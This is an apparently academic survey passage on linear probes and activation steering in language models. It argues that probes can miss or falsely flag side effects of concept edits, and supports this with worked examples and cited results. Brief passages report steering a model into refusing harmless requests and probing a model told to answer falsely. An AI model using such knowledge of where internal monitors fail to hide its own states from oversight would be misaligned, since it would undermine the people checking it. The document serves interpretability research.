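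### Which direction changes the output?

Sadeghi and Becker, in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, have the best evidence on this. Their range of directions, from a discriminant to the difference of means, is

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where I is the identity matrix and Σ is again the covariance within the classes. When λ is small, the inverse covariance shapes the direction, and the result cancels background variation as in the example above. When λ is large, it swamps the covariance and leaves only Δμ. They measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate.

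Each truthfulness or sentiment direction served as both a probe and a steering vector in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the model's preference for a true answer over the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of a positive word over a negative one after the opening of a restaurant or shop review. Stronger steering usually has a bigger effect, so all directions were compared at the same side effect, measured as the change in the model's predictions on neutral text.

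Probing worked best near λ = τ, where the AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at Δμ. Steering worked best much closer to Δμ, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. The table gives the effect of steering at λ = τ as a fraction of the effect of Δμ. The probes and the steering used somewhat different texts in the main experiment, so the last column gives the result of a control with matched texts.

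| Concept | Model | AUROC of the best probe | Effect at λ = τ relative to Δμ | The same with matched texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.960 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.981 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

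The odd value of 1.30 arises mostly because Δμ steered Gemma much less when the prompt contained no instruction. Even then, the best steering directions were closer to Δμ than the best probes were.

Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison for two concepts at ten depths in each of three models, giving 60 combinations. Steering worked better with directions closer to Δμ in 59 of them. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where Δμ did not steer at all. The ranges of good probing and good steering directions were separate in 55 of the 60 combinations and overlapped in the other five, including the exception.

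They also tried to predict the steering results from geometry. If the output responds only to the part of a push that lies along Δμ, then the effect of a push along w_λ should be proportional to the push's length times the cosine between w_λ and Δμ. This rule reproduced the shape of the measured curves, with correlations between 0.91 and 1.00, but it underestimated the size of the effects throughout in Gemma and for some sentiment directions in the other two models.

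The defender needs g to extract truthfulness with the probe's weights. If it did, the probe's own direction would change the output more per unit of length than any other. The limit on side effects also allowed pushes in that direction to be 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as pushes along Δμ, which would have added to its advantage. Yet in the main experiment it had only 21% to 64% as much effect as Δμ, so g apparently does not extract truthfulness the way the probe does. The case is weaker for sentiment, because the best probe steered about as well as Δμ in the main experiment, and the difference became large only with matched texts.

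Gemma is the most extreme case. Its difference of means for truthfulness has an AUROC of 0.596, so it is nearly useless as a probe, but adding it to the activation still changes the model's preferences between answers.

Sadeghi and Becker compute all their directions from a formula rather than training a probe by gradient descent. With unlimited data, logistic regression would arrive at the discriminant for Gaussian classes with the same covariance. But when there are fewer examples than coordinates and a plane can separate the classes, a logistic probe with almost no penalty on its weights tends towards the direction with the widest margin instead. They therefore restrict their conclusion to the closed-form directions. Li and colleagues used trained probes when they compared the two kinds of direction on LLaMA-7B, and the difference of means steered better there too, although they did not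 hold the side effect fixed.

The experiment also compares directions for one concept at a time, with no non-target probes. Applying its result to specificity requires assuming that the simple rule also holds for a non-target concept j. An edit along u then affects the network's use of j in proportion to Δμ_j·u, while the probe's output changes by w_j·u. At the probing end of the range, the cosine between w and Δμ was between 0.25 and 0.46. If the cosine is 0.25, a unit vector perpendicular to w_j can have a component of √(1 − 0.25²) = 0.97 along Δμ_j; if it is 0.46, the component can be 0.89. In the worst case, the edit is almost exactly along the concept's pattern, yet the probe's output does not change. A random edit would not do this, because in thousands of dimensions it would be nearly perpendicular to both vectors, but edits computed from related concepts are not random.

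### Probes trained on correlated concepts

The correlations that mattered in the last two sections were between coordinates within a class, but correlations between concepts can also distort a probe. This is unsurprising when the distortion makes the probe more accurate, as with edema and lung opacity. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that it can happen even when there is no accuracy to gain.

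Their setting is as favorable to the probe as possible. The activation splits into two separate groups of coordinates, z_p for the concept that the probe should detect and z_m for the network's main task. The coordinates z_p alone are enough to classify every training example correctly. Training chooses the weights with the largest margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. (Logistic regression without a penalty converges to the same weights on separable data, under mild conditions.) By Lemma 3.1, if z_m also predicts the concept label correctly on the examples nearest the boundary of the ideal probe, the trained probe will have a nonzero weight on z_m.

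Their illustration is a classifier that predicts someone's profession, from which a researcher wants to remove gender. We can put numbers to it with one profession coordinate m, one gender coordinate p, and four training examples:

| Profession coordinate m | Gender coordinate p | Gender label | Distance from the boundary, weights (0, 1) | Distance from the boundary, weights (1, 1)/√2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
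| 1 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| −1 | 3 | +1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| 1 | −3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |

The ideal gender probe has weights (0, 1) on profession and gender, and it classifies everyone correctly with a margin of 1. Weights of (1, 1)/√2 also classify everyone correctly, but with a margin of 1.41, so training selects them. The resulting probe gives profession and gender equal weight.

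The signs of m and p are independent across the four examples, agreeing on the two near the boundary and disagreeing on the two far from it. Discarding examples to make the labels independent would therefore not have prevented the problem here, although it does remove the more obvious reason for the probe to use profession.

Projecting out this gender direction, as in the first step of INLP, turns the pair (m, p) into ((m − p)/2, (p − m)/2). Suppose two people have the same profession, m = 1, but gender coordinates of 3 and −3. Their profession coordinates become −1 and 2. A profession classifier that uses only the sign of m gave both people the same answer before the edit, but now gives them opposite answers because of their gender. The gender probe gives both a score of zero, as though the edit had removed gender.

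Theorem 3.2 generalises the example. If the probe has weights on both groups of coordinates, the first projection mixes them, and later projections cannot undo this. If the probe has weights only on the main-task coordinates, the first projection damages those coordinates and leaves the concept untouched. Each further projection in a new direction also shortens the activation, so enough of them may reduce it to zero.

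In this example, a separate probe for profession would have sounded the alarm. But the same slanted gender probe causes a false all-clear if we reverse the roles and try to edit profession while protecting gender. The plain edit u = (1, 0) changes profession and nothing else. It shifts the gender probe's reading by 0.71, though, so a careful researcher orthogonalises it:

u′ = (1, 0) − ½(1, 1) = (½, −½)

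After the correction, the edit no longer moves the gender reading, but it moves the gender coordinate as far as the profession coordinate. The original edit was specific, so the correction introduced the side effect it was meant to remove.

### What happened to classifiers that ignored the concept

To test the theory without its assumptions, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the unwanted concept, so the classifiers did not use it. They then froze the classifiers and ran INLP on them. Removing the concept from the activation should not change these classifiers' predictions.

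They used four datasets:

- In a synthetic dataset, the classifier detects number words such as "fifteen", and the concept to remove is sentence length.
- In MultiNLI, it decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept is the presence of negation words such as "nobody".
- In Twitter-PAN16, it detects whether a tweet mentions another user, and the concept is the author's gender.
- In Twitter-AAE, it predicts a tweet's sentiment, and the concept is the author's race.

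For each dataset, they varied how often the main label and the concept label agreed in the data used for INLP, from 50% (no correlation) up.

INLP lowered the accuracy of classifiers that had never used the concepts it was removing. On the synthetic data, accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%) at every level of agreement, and it fell faster when agreement was higher. On MultiNLI, it fell to chance at every level of agreement except 50%. On the two Twitter datasets, it fell below 60% when the labels were correlated.

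The usual precaution is to stop projecting once accuracy on the main task starts to drop, but this can leave the classifier relying on the concept more than it did at the start. On the synthetic data, researchers can measure this reliance directly by changing a sentence's length and seeing how much the prediction changes. With 80% agreement, accuracy began to drop at around the seventh projection. At that point, changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP.

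The gender or race of a tweet's author is harder to edit, so Kumar and colleagues propose a "spuriousness score" for real data. It uses examples where the usual correlation doesn't hold, such as contradictions without negation words. If a classifier has accuracy A on these examples, and one known to ignore the concept has accuracy A*, the score is |1 − A/A*|. With accuracies of 60% and 80%, it is 0.25. On the synthetic data, the score had a correlation of 0.83 with the direct measurement. The score can also be applied to the probes. In the early rounds of INLP on the synthetic data, it rose almost to its maximum of 1, which means the probes relied heavily on main-task features.

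These results also count against amnesic probing, a popular way of finding out whether a network uses a concept. This method removes the concept with INLP and treats a drop in accuracy as evidence that the network was using it. Here accuracy dropped for classifiers that did not use the concept at all.

Kumar and colleagues prove a related result for adversarial removal, which trains a network and a probe together so that the probe fails. The probe can be equally accurate on two versions of the network when only one has stopped using the concept, and the training objective can rate the version that still uses it as better. In their experiments on the two Twitter datasets, adversarial training did not significantly reduce the spuriousness score.

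### How far does this evidence reach?

Canby and colleagues give two reasons not to use such findings against causal probing in general. First, the earlier studies tested whether a model could still be fine-tuned to use a concept after the concept was removed, whereas causal probing tests whether an existing model already uses it. Second, the studies tested only linear methods for removing a concept, not nonlinear edits or edits that set a concept to a new value.

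The first objection seems only partly right about Kumar and colleagues. They fine-tuned their language models for each real task, so the evidence does not come from general-purpose models. But in the main experiments, they froze the classifier before running INLP and did not let it adapt afterwards, which is close to the situation in causal probing.

The second objection is correct about the experiments but less so about the theory. Lemma 3.1 concerns the probe's weights, however they are later used. If the gender probe has weights w = (1, 1)/√2, then adding a multiple of w changes the profession coordinate, just as projecting out w does. AlterRep takes its directions from INLP, so it inherits any slant in them. The gradual destruction of the whole activation does not carry over, because a single shift in one direction destroys nothing. The lemma also doesn't cover nonlinear probes. Kumar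 and colleagues only conjecture that other probe-based methods fail in similar ways, and in Canby and colleagues' experiment, edits that set a new value rank well above removal.

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes for ten simple topics, such as chess, coffee and yoga, in four language models. Every probe reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data, yet steering with the probes' weights required considerably larger additive edits than steering with directions derived from the model's own output vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations in the training sentences. They may well be right, but the gap between filter and pattern would also make a perfectly accurate probe steer poorly, and their experiment does not separate the two explanations.

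### Concepts without a probe

Even if every probe were ideal, the check would cover only the concepts on the researcher's list. In the X-ray example, suppose the activation also encodes whether the image came from a portable machine, which hospitals tend to use for patients too ill to leave their beds. A network could easily have learned to associate portable machines with severe illness. An edit to edema that also shifts this feature would change the output, but the probe readings for all the other labelled findings could stay the same.

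Text quality is another property that usually has no probe. Bhalla and colleagues had a language model rate the coherence of steered text, and confirmed that its ratings agreed well with people's. Coherence fell as the edits became stronger, for every steering method they tried. With the yoga probe at its highest strength, one model began a sentence about its favourite author and then repeated "the one and only" until the text ended. Probes for chess, coffee and the other topics could not have detected this loss of coherence, since incoherent text need not be about any of them. Asking the model to write about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the edits.

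Keeping the edit short limits side effects even on features that aren't on the list. An edit of length α cannot change the score of any linear feature with a unit weight vector by more than α, even one that nobody has named. This bound applies only at the edited layer and not to the output, because later layers can amplify a small change.

Unprobed features may also help explain the side effect that Hahm and colleagues found after orthogonalising their steering vector. The gap between filter and pattern can't explain it, because they removed the vector's overlap with a difference of means, which estimates the pattern. The second trait presumably came back through another part of the steering vector, or through how later layers combine features.

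How features combine matters because a network can use a concept nonlinearly even when a linear probe detects it perfectly. Let t be the target concept and c a non-target concept, each +1 or −1 and independent of the other, and let the activation be

h = (t, tc, c)

A linear probe with weights (0, 0, 1) returns c exactly. Suppose the network instead computes c by multiplying the first two coordinates, which works because t · tc = c. For an input with t = 1, subtracting 2 from the first coordinate changes t to −1. This edit looks specific because it changes only one coordinate, which holds only the target concept, and the probe's reading for c stays the same. But the product of the first two coordinates is now −c, so the network behaves as though c had flipped as well.

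A different linear probe would not help, because the only one that returns c on every unedited input has weights (0, 0, 1), and it does not detect the change. A nonlinear probe could learn to multiply the first two coordinates, but it could just as well learn to copy the third, since both methods are perfectly accurate on unedited activations.

It is hard to say how often real networks store concepts in such products, but they can retain information that linear methods miss. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that after linear methods had removed a concept from an image model, a quadratic classifier could still recover information about it from the covariance of the activations.

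## How can the probes see a side effect that the model ignores?

A false alarm occurs when an edit changes the probe reading for a non-target concept but does not change how the network uses that concept. In the three-coordinate example, the edit (2, 0, 1) caused a false alarm because it moved a copy of c that the network never used. A researcher who believes a false alarm may throw away a good edit, or may orthogonalise it and introduce a real side effect, as happened with the slanted gender probe.

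### Copies that the network does not use

BERT stores some information about syntax more than once. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) split each 768-entry activation from BERT's fourth layer into two halves. They then estimated how much information each half, and the whole activation, carried about a word's depth in the parse tree, the diagram of how a sentence's phrases nest. Their measure was mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the halves held entirely different information about depth, their two estimates would add up to no more than the estimate for the whole.

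| Model | First half | Second half | Whole | Sum of halves minus whole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT without fine-tuning | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| BERT fine-tuned to answer questions | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Either half contains nearly as much information about depth as the whole. The estimates are lower bounds, so the figure for the whole could be too low, which would exaggerate the overlap. But it would have to be more than 2 nats too low to account for all of the overlap.

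Tucker and colleagues used gradient descent to edit activations until a probe's output was close to a parse they had chosen. Their probes were small neural networks, not linear ones. If the activations contain more than one copy of the syntax, and the probe uses one copy while the upper layers use another, the edit will change the probe's output as intended without changing the model's output. A researcher may then wrongly conclude that the model does not use syntax.

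To make a probe use every copy, they applied dropout, which hides a random fraction α of the probe's inputs in each training batch. A linear probe shows why this spreads the weights. Let two coordinates both hold c, which is +1 or −1, and let the probe predict c with weights a and b. With the usual rescaling of the inputs that remain, the expected squared error is

(1 − a − b)² + (α / (1 − α)) (a² + b²)

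Without dropout, the second term is zero and every pair of weights that adds up to 1 is equally good. With α = 0.4, the error is 0.67 for the weights (0, 1) and 0.33 for (½, ½). The error is larger for (0, 1) because that probe relies on a single copy and receives no signal when dropout removes it.

The test sentences were ambiguous. In "The man saw the girl and the dog [MASK] tall", for example, the choice between a singular and a plural verb depends on the parse. Edits from ordinary depth probes changed BERT's choice little or not at all, while edits from depth probes with 40% dropout changed it much more. Edits from ordinary probes for the distance between words in the parse tree also changed the choice, so dropout was not always necessary.

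In the question-answering model, ordinary depth probes gave noisy results and ordinary distance probes had a small effect. An earlier study had concluded from such results that the model did not use syntax, but dropout probes produced larger and more stable effects. When Tucker and colleagues used dropout probes to insert the correct parse into the activations for 288 hard questions, the model's answers improved.

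No edit moved the sentence-inference models' predicted probabilities by more than 1 percentage point at any dropout rate, even though the edits changed the probes' readings. Either these models do not use syntax for the task, or they use it in a form that none of the probes captured. The first explanation is plausible because the models gave the same answer to every test prompt.

These experiments concern the concept being edited, but a probe's reading for a non-target concept can also change without affecting the model's output, for the same reason. Training a validation probe with dropout does not solve this problem. A probe that uses every copy of a concept will miss fewer side effects, but it will also react when an edit changes a copy that the network ignores. In the three-coordinate example, dropout would select the weights (0, ½, ½), which gave the same reading for the harmful edit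 and the harmless one. Dropout also made Tucker and colleagues' probes less accurate, so someone choosing probes by accuracy would not have picked the ones trained with dropout.

### Redundancy in newer networks

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found redundancy in several kinds of network, including transformers and Mamba models, which use a recurrent state instead of attention. Jiang trained small models on tasks with a known running answer. In one task, parity, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Jiang trained a linear probe for the running answer, projected out the probe's direction while the model ran, and measured the model's accuracy.

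On parity, this projection gives the probe the same score for every input, which is the largest side effect a probe can show. But the model's accuracy on parity, and on a second task that combines permutations, fell by only 0% to 4.9%. A new probe trained on the edited activations usually recovered the old probe's accuracy. With one direction removed, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old probe's in 58 of 60 runs across all the tasks.

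Jiang next used INLP to remove many directions, often close to 100 of the 128 available. In nine of ten combinations of model and task, this reduced accuracy above chance by 78% to 98%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%. So the models depended on the concept, but depended little on the one direction the probe used.

In one training run of a Mamba model, after INLP had removed 23 directions, a new linear probe for parity was correct 51.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Every linear probe at that layer would have suggested that the concept was gone, but the model still solved the task as well as before.

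However, some alarms were correct. On a task that requires tracking how deeply brackets are nested, removing the probe's single direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by close to a third, even though a new probe could still decode the depth perfectly.

These networks are small by current standards. The largest that Jiang swept layer by layer has 410 million parameters, and a further check used a frozen network with 1.4 billion. Most of the others were trained or fine-tuned on the concept in question. Redundancy may grow with width. In pretrained models with 768 or more channels, removing 256 directions hid the concept from linear probes in only 4 of 16 cases.

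### Probes that partly measure the edited concept

An edit can also trigger a false alarm without touching any copy of the non-target concept. Let t be the target concept and c a non-target concept, each 1 when present and 0 when absent, and suppose the probe for c has the score

c + 0.4t

The score is 1 or 1.4 when c is present and 0 or 0.4 when c is absent. The probe therefore separates the classes perfectly, but even an ideal edit, which removes only t, lowers the score by 0.4. Kumar and colleagues' lemma gives one reason training can favour such a probe.

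Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses a similar example and measures the size of this effect in practice. Klein uses the term "nuisance" for an attribute that a probe should not respond to. In a specificity check, the edit's target concept is a nuisance for every other probe.

The study covers four concept-nuisance pairs and two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each pair and model, Klein trained 70 linear probes, varying the layer and the training method. In the main experiment, the concept and the nuisance agreed in 90% of the training examples. Klein then rewrote test texts so that only the nuisance changed. For example, an edit might turn a restaurant review's praise for the food into a complaint but leave the remarks about service unchanged. Two language models checked the edits and discarded those that changed the wrong things.

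Sensitivity here means the average shift in the probe's score when the nuisance changes, as a fraction of the gap between the concept's two classes. A value of 1 would mean that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the concept. The table gives the range for probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

| What the probe should measure | Nuisance that the edit changes | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
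| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Whether a biography is of a surgeon or a nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Whether a product review is negative | Negation words | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Whether a product review is negative | First-person words | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

Edits that only replaced neutral words with synonyms had a median effect of 0.01 to 0.06. A probe's accuracy did not reliably predict its sensitivity. Among probes with competitive accuracy, the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

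Part of this shift might come from the language model. Perhaps reviewers who hate the food tend to dislike the service too, and the model adjusts its estimate of the service accordingly. But when Klein trained probes on data in which the concept and the nuisance were independent, most of the average shift disappeared. The language model was the same in both cases, so most of the original shift must have come from the probes. On the biographies and product reviews, the average sensitivity of nearly all-best probes fell to within 0.08 of zero.

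The side effect was harder to remove in the restaurant reviews. For Qwen, the median average shift was only 0.07, but the median size of the shift on individual reviews was 0.25, because positive and negative shifts cancelled out in the average. The directions for food and service also had a cosine between 0.65 and 0.83. This overlap could mean that the model represents both as general approval, in which case editing one might really affect the other. Klein's experiment cannot determine whether this happens, because it measures what a score tracks in the text, not what the model computes with it.

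Klein edits texts, whereas a probe-derived edit changes activations directly. But a linear probe's average score shift is the dot product of its weight vector with the average change in the activation. So if an activation edit added exactly the average change that a new opinion of the food produces, the service probe's average score would shift by the same amount as it does when Klein edits the texts. Actual probe-derived edits usually move activations in other directions too, and they can produce activations that no text produces, so Klein's figures do not predict the probe's scores after these edits.

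Nuisance labels help in choosing a better probe. Klein picked the probe that was most accurate on examples where the concept and the nuisance disagreed, such as reviews that praised the service and criticised the food. Choosing this way instead of by overall accuracy lowered Qwen's sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 on restaurants and from 0.22 to 0.13 on biographies. When the candidates included probes trained after projecting out the nuisance, sensitivity fell to 0.34 and 0.03. The average loss of AUROC was at most 0.012.

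### Readings outside the training data

Researchers train a probe on activations from real inputs, but then apply it to activations that an edit has changed. *Curveball Steering* (2026), for example, trains linear classifiers on a set of activations and then uses them to score steered activations for the presence of a behaviour. These scores are valid only if the classifiers still work on steered activations.

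Edits often produce activations unlike those that occur naturally in the model. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) compared natural activations with the results of three common kinds of edit, including one that adds a difference of means. In all three cases, the distribution of edited activations was further from the natural distribution than resampled natural activations were. They also prove that a simple edit combining coordinates from two real activations can have this effect. Suppose the activations of one class fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre.

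A linear probe's score keeps rising or falling outside the range of its training data, so the score doesn't show when the probe is extrapolating. The problem is worst for coordinates that barely vary. Researchers often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation σ before training a probe. Jiang points out that converting the weights back to the original coordinates divides them by σ as well, so coordinates with little variation get large weights. If σ is 0.01 and the probe's weight on the standardised coordinate is 0.5, the weight on the original coordinate is 50. An edit that moves this coordinate by 0.1 shifts the score by 5, enough to raise a logistic probe's probability from 50% to 99.3%. The edit moves the coordinate by ten standard deviations, but the change may still be too small to affect the layers above.

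Upper layers can also be insensitive to large changes. Grant and colleagues define the behavioural null-space as the set of changes v that leave the output the same for every activation h under consideration:

g(h + v) = g(h)

If an edit adds a vector v that doesn't affect the model's output, any probe whose weight vector w satisfies w·v ≠ 0 raises a false alarm. For example, suppose a network uses only the sign of a coordinate. An edit that reduces the coordinate from 3 to 1 changes the reading of a probe that uses the coordinate, but not the network's output.

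An activation can be unnatural even when its probe readings look normal. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, generated random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, so any linear probe's scores must have the same average and spread on both sets. But real activations tended to grow in length as they passed through a layer, whereas the artificial ones often shrank. At the best layer, this difference alone separated the two sets with an AUROC between 0.965 and 0.997 in versions of Llama, Qwen and OLMo.

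### Later layers can undo the change

As the artificial activations passed through more layers, they behaved more like real ones. Finlayson and colleagues explain this with "basins", regions of activation space in which later layers pull nearby activations together. They found these basins by moving an activation along a circle and measuring how fast a later layer's output changed. The output changed slowly near a real activation and quickly at the barrier between two real activations.

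On this account, steering changes behaviour by pushing an activation over a barrier. Researchers found one basin for refusing a request and another for complying in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Moving a single token's activation into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

If non-target concepts have similar basins, a false alarm at low edit strength can become a real side effect at higher strength. The probe's reading changes in proportion to the strength α, but the output might hardly change until the activation crosses a barrier, and then change abruptly. Finlayson and colleagues did not test side effects on non-target concepts, so this is an extrapolation from their results.

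*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) followed edits through the layers of diffusion language models, which generate text by cleaning up a noisy version over many steps. It probed the models for a signal of how far this process had got. After an edit to the signal at layer 6, the probe readings at first differed from the unedited ones, but became nearly indistinguishable in the final blocks. The difference persisted when the edit pushed the signal towards extreme values. A researcher who probed only layer 6 would therefore have flagged both the edits that the network later corrected and those that it did not.

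*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that the amount of an injected vector remaining along its original direction decayed exponentially over the later layers. Those layers must have been adding something that pointed the other way, because the vector would otherwise have stayed at full size in the transformer's running sum.

Recovery can even be visible in the text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, steered models sometimes abandoned an answer and started again. Removing internal features associated with self-correction reduced this behaviour by 25%.

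We still can't assume that a network will repair an edit. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that steering along a straight line tended to push a model's next-token predictions away from those it makes on real data, so in that case the disturbance reached the output.

### Features that move the probe more than the output

One can also look for false alarms by breaking an activation into smaller parts. A sparse autoencoder represents an activation as a sum of features, each with its own direction, and only a few features are active at a time. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used one with 16,384 features to study a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly.

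They ranked the features by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, although chance would give fewer than one. They then removed 16 features at a time. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe list shifted the probe's reading by 24% and changed 6% of the answers. Removing features that ranked high on both lists shifted the reading by 5% but changed 13% of the answers. Removing random features changed 1% of the answers.

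So an edit that disturbed the probe-only features would shift the probe's reading a lot but change the model's behaviour only a little. Large shifts in the reading can also accompany larger changes in behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues also selected 16 features by their actual contribution to the probe's score, which accounts for how strongly each one is active. Removing these caused both the largest shift in the reading, 40%, and the most changed answers, 17.6%.

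In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that the features behind a probe's score are largely separate from those behind the generated text. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to the probe's score and which to the next token. Then they removed the features they had traced only to the probe's score. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B, with the last column calculated from the paper's approximate feature counts.

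| Concept | Probe score before | Probe score after | Next tokens changed | Share of the probe's features also in the token's graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 47% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 | 0% | 46% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 | 0% | 60% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 53% |

The false alarms for toxicity and sentiment are large. The probe's score fell by more than half or changed sign, but the most likely next token never changed. Removing the features found only in the token's graph changed 92% to 100% of next tokens but barely moved the probe's score.

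About half of the features in the probe's graph also appear in the token's graph, so "largely separate" is too strong. The experiment is also partly circular. Palit and colleagues kept only the features that accounted for most of the effect on each token. They had therefore already classed the probe-only features as unimportant for the token, and removing them was unlikely to change many tokens. The result does confirm that the tracing method works for three of the four concepts, and that features unimportant for the next token can account for much of a probe's score. It doesn't show whether later tokens would have changed.

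*Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a related mismatch in Gemma. The paper studies the realization effect, people's tendency to take different risks after losses on paper than after losses they have actually incurred. A linear probe could read the relevant condition from Gemma's activations, but steering the representation did not control the model's behaviour.

### When the model ignores a change only on the tested inputs

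Researchers can call an alarm false only if they know that the network ignores the change, and they can observe this only on the inputs they test. Suppose an X-ray network uses one copy of "fracture" for images taken from the front and another for images taken from the side. An edit to edema disturbs the second copy, and the fracture probe reacts. If all the test images come from the front, the output will show no side effect and the probe will appear wrong.

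Grant and colleagues call such effects "dormant behavioural changes" and construct a small network that has one. It sorts inputs into classes A, B and C, and its activation has four coordinates. To turn a B into an A, they add the difference between the two class means:

(0, 0, 1, 0) + (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5)

One unit in the next layer adds the first two coordinates, subtracts the other two, and outputs zero if the result is negative. It outputs zero for every natural A and B in the example, but 0.5 after the edit. This unit contributes to the score for C, along with a number v that comes from the rest of the input.

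| Class | Score before the edit | Score after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | v − 1 | v − 0.5 |

The network resolves ties in favour of the earlier letter. When v is below 0.75, the edit therefore changes the answer from B to A, as intended. When v is between 0.75 and 1.25, the edit changes the answer from B to C instead. If every test input had a v below 0.75, a probe that detected a change in C would look like a false alarm. Ruling out such an effect would require testing every possible context, which Grant and colleagues acknowledge is infeasible in practice.

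## How much does a separately trained probe fix?

The usual response to the circularity objection is to train a second set of probes and use them only to judge the edit. Canby and colleagues did this most thoroughly, separating the two sets of probes in several ways at once. Each kind of separation reduces error from a different source, some only slightly.

### Scoring an edit with validation probes

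The test case uses sentences like the one about the boy with the keys. The target concept is whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural. The only non-target concept is whether the noun just before the masked verb ("keys") is singular or plural, when that noun is not the subject. The sentences come from a collection of more than a million taken from Wikipedia. Canby and colleagues use 40% of them to train the validation probes, another 40% to train the edit probes, and 20% to test the edits.

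They also discard sentences from the validation probes' share of the data until the subject's number and the second noun's number are statistically independent. In the raw data, when a test sentence has a second noun, that noun is singular in about 86% of sentences with a singular subject but only 71% of those with a plural subject. If they kept every sentence, a probe for the second noun's number might partly measure the subject's number.

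For each test sentence, they edit the subject's number in the activation at the masked word and run the validation probes on the activation before and after the edit. They compare the two readings by total variation distance (δ), half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a concept with two values, δ is the size of the change in either probability.

Completeness measures whether the target reading reached its goal. If the edit sets a new value, it is

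c = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

where P̂ is the validation probe's reading after the edit, and P* gives the new value a probability of 1. If the edit removes the concept, P* divides the probability equally among the concept's k values, and the distance is rescaled so that the score still runs from 0 to 1:

c = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · δ(P̂, P*)

Selectivity compares the non-target reading after the edit, P̂_j, with the reading before it, P_j:

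s = 1 − δ(P̂_j, P_j) / m,  where m = max(1 − min P_j, max P_j)

The divisor m is the largest change possible from the starting point. Suppose the probe for the second noun gives (0.9, 0.1) for plural and singular before the edit and (0.6, 0.4) after it, a distance of 0.3. The largest possible change is from (0.9, 0.1) to (0, 1), a distance of 0.9, so the selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or 0.67.

Canby and colleagues average both scores over the test sentences and combine the averages C and S into a harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

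R = 2CS / (C + S)

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but close to zero completeness. The harmonic mean of the two is therefore close to zero, while an ordinary average would be at least 0.5.

Because selectivity uses probabilities, it depends heavily on how confident the probe was before the edit. Suppose an additive edit lowers a logistic probe's score by 5 on every input. An input that started at a score of 8 goes from a probability of 0.9997 to 0.953, for a selectivity of 0.95. An input that started at 1 goes from 0.73 to 0.02, for a selectivity of 0.02, although the edit moved both activations by the same vector. A confident validation probe can therefore make an edit look more selective than a less confident probe would, even if their weights differ only in scale.

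### What the validation probes found

Canby and colleagues tested six kinds of edit. AlterRep and INLP are the linear methods described earlier. R-LACE also removes a concept by projection, but trains the projection against a classifier that tries to recover the concept. The other three are the gradient-based edits mentioned earlier, which are attacks from research on fooling image classifiers and change each coordinate by at most ε. FGSM takes one step of size ε in every coordinate, PGD takes 40 smaller steps, and AutoAttack combines several attacks.

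Each method has a setting for its strength. The table gives the scores in BERT's final layer at the setting with the highest reliability.

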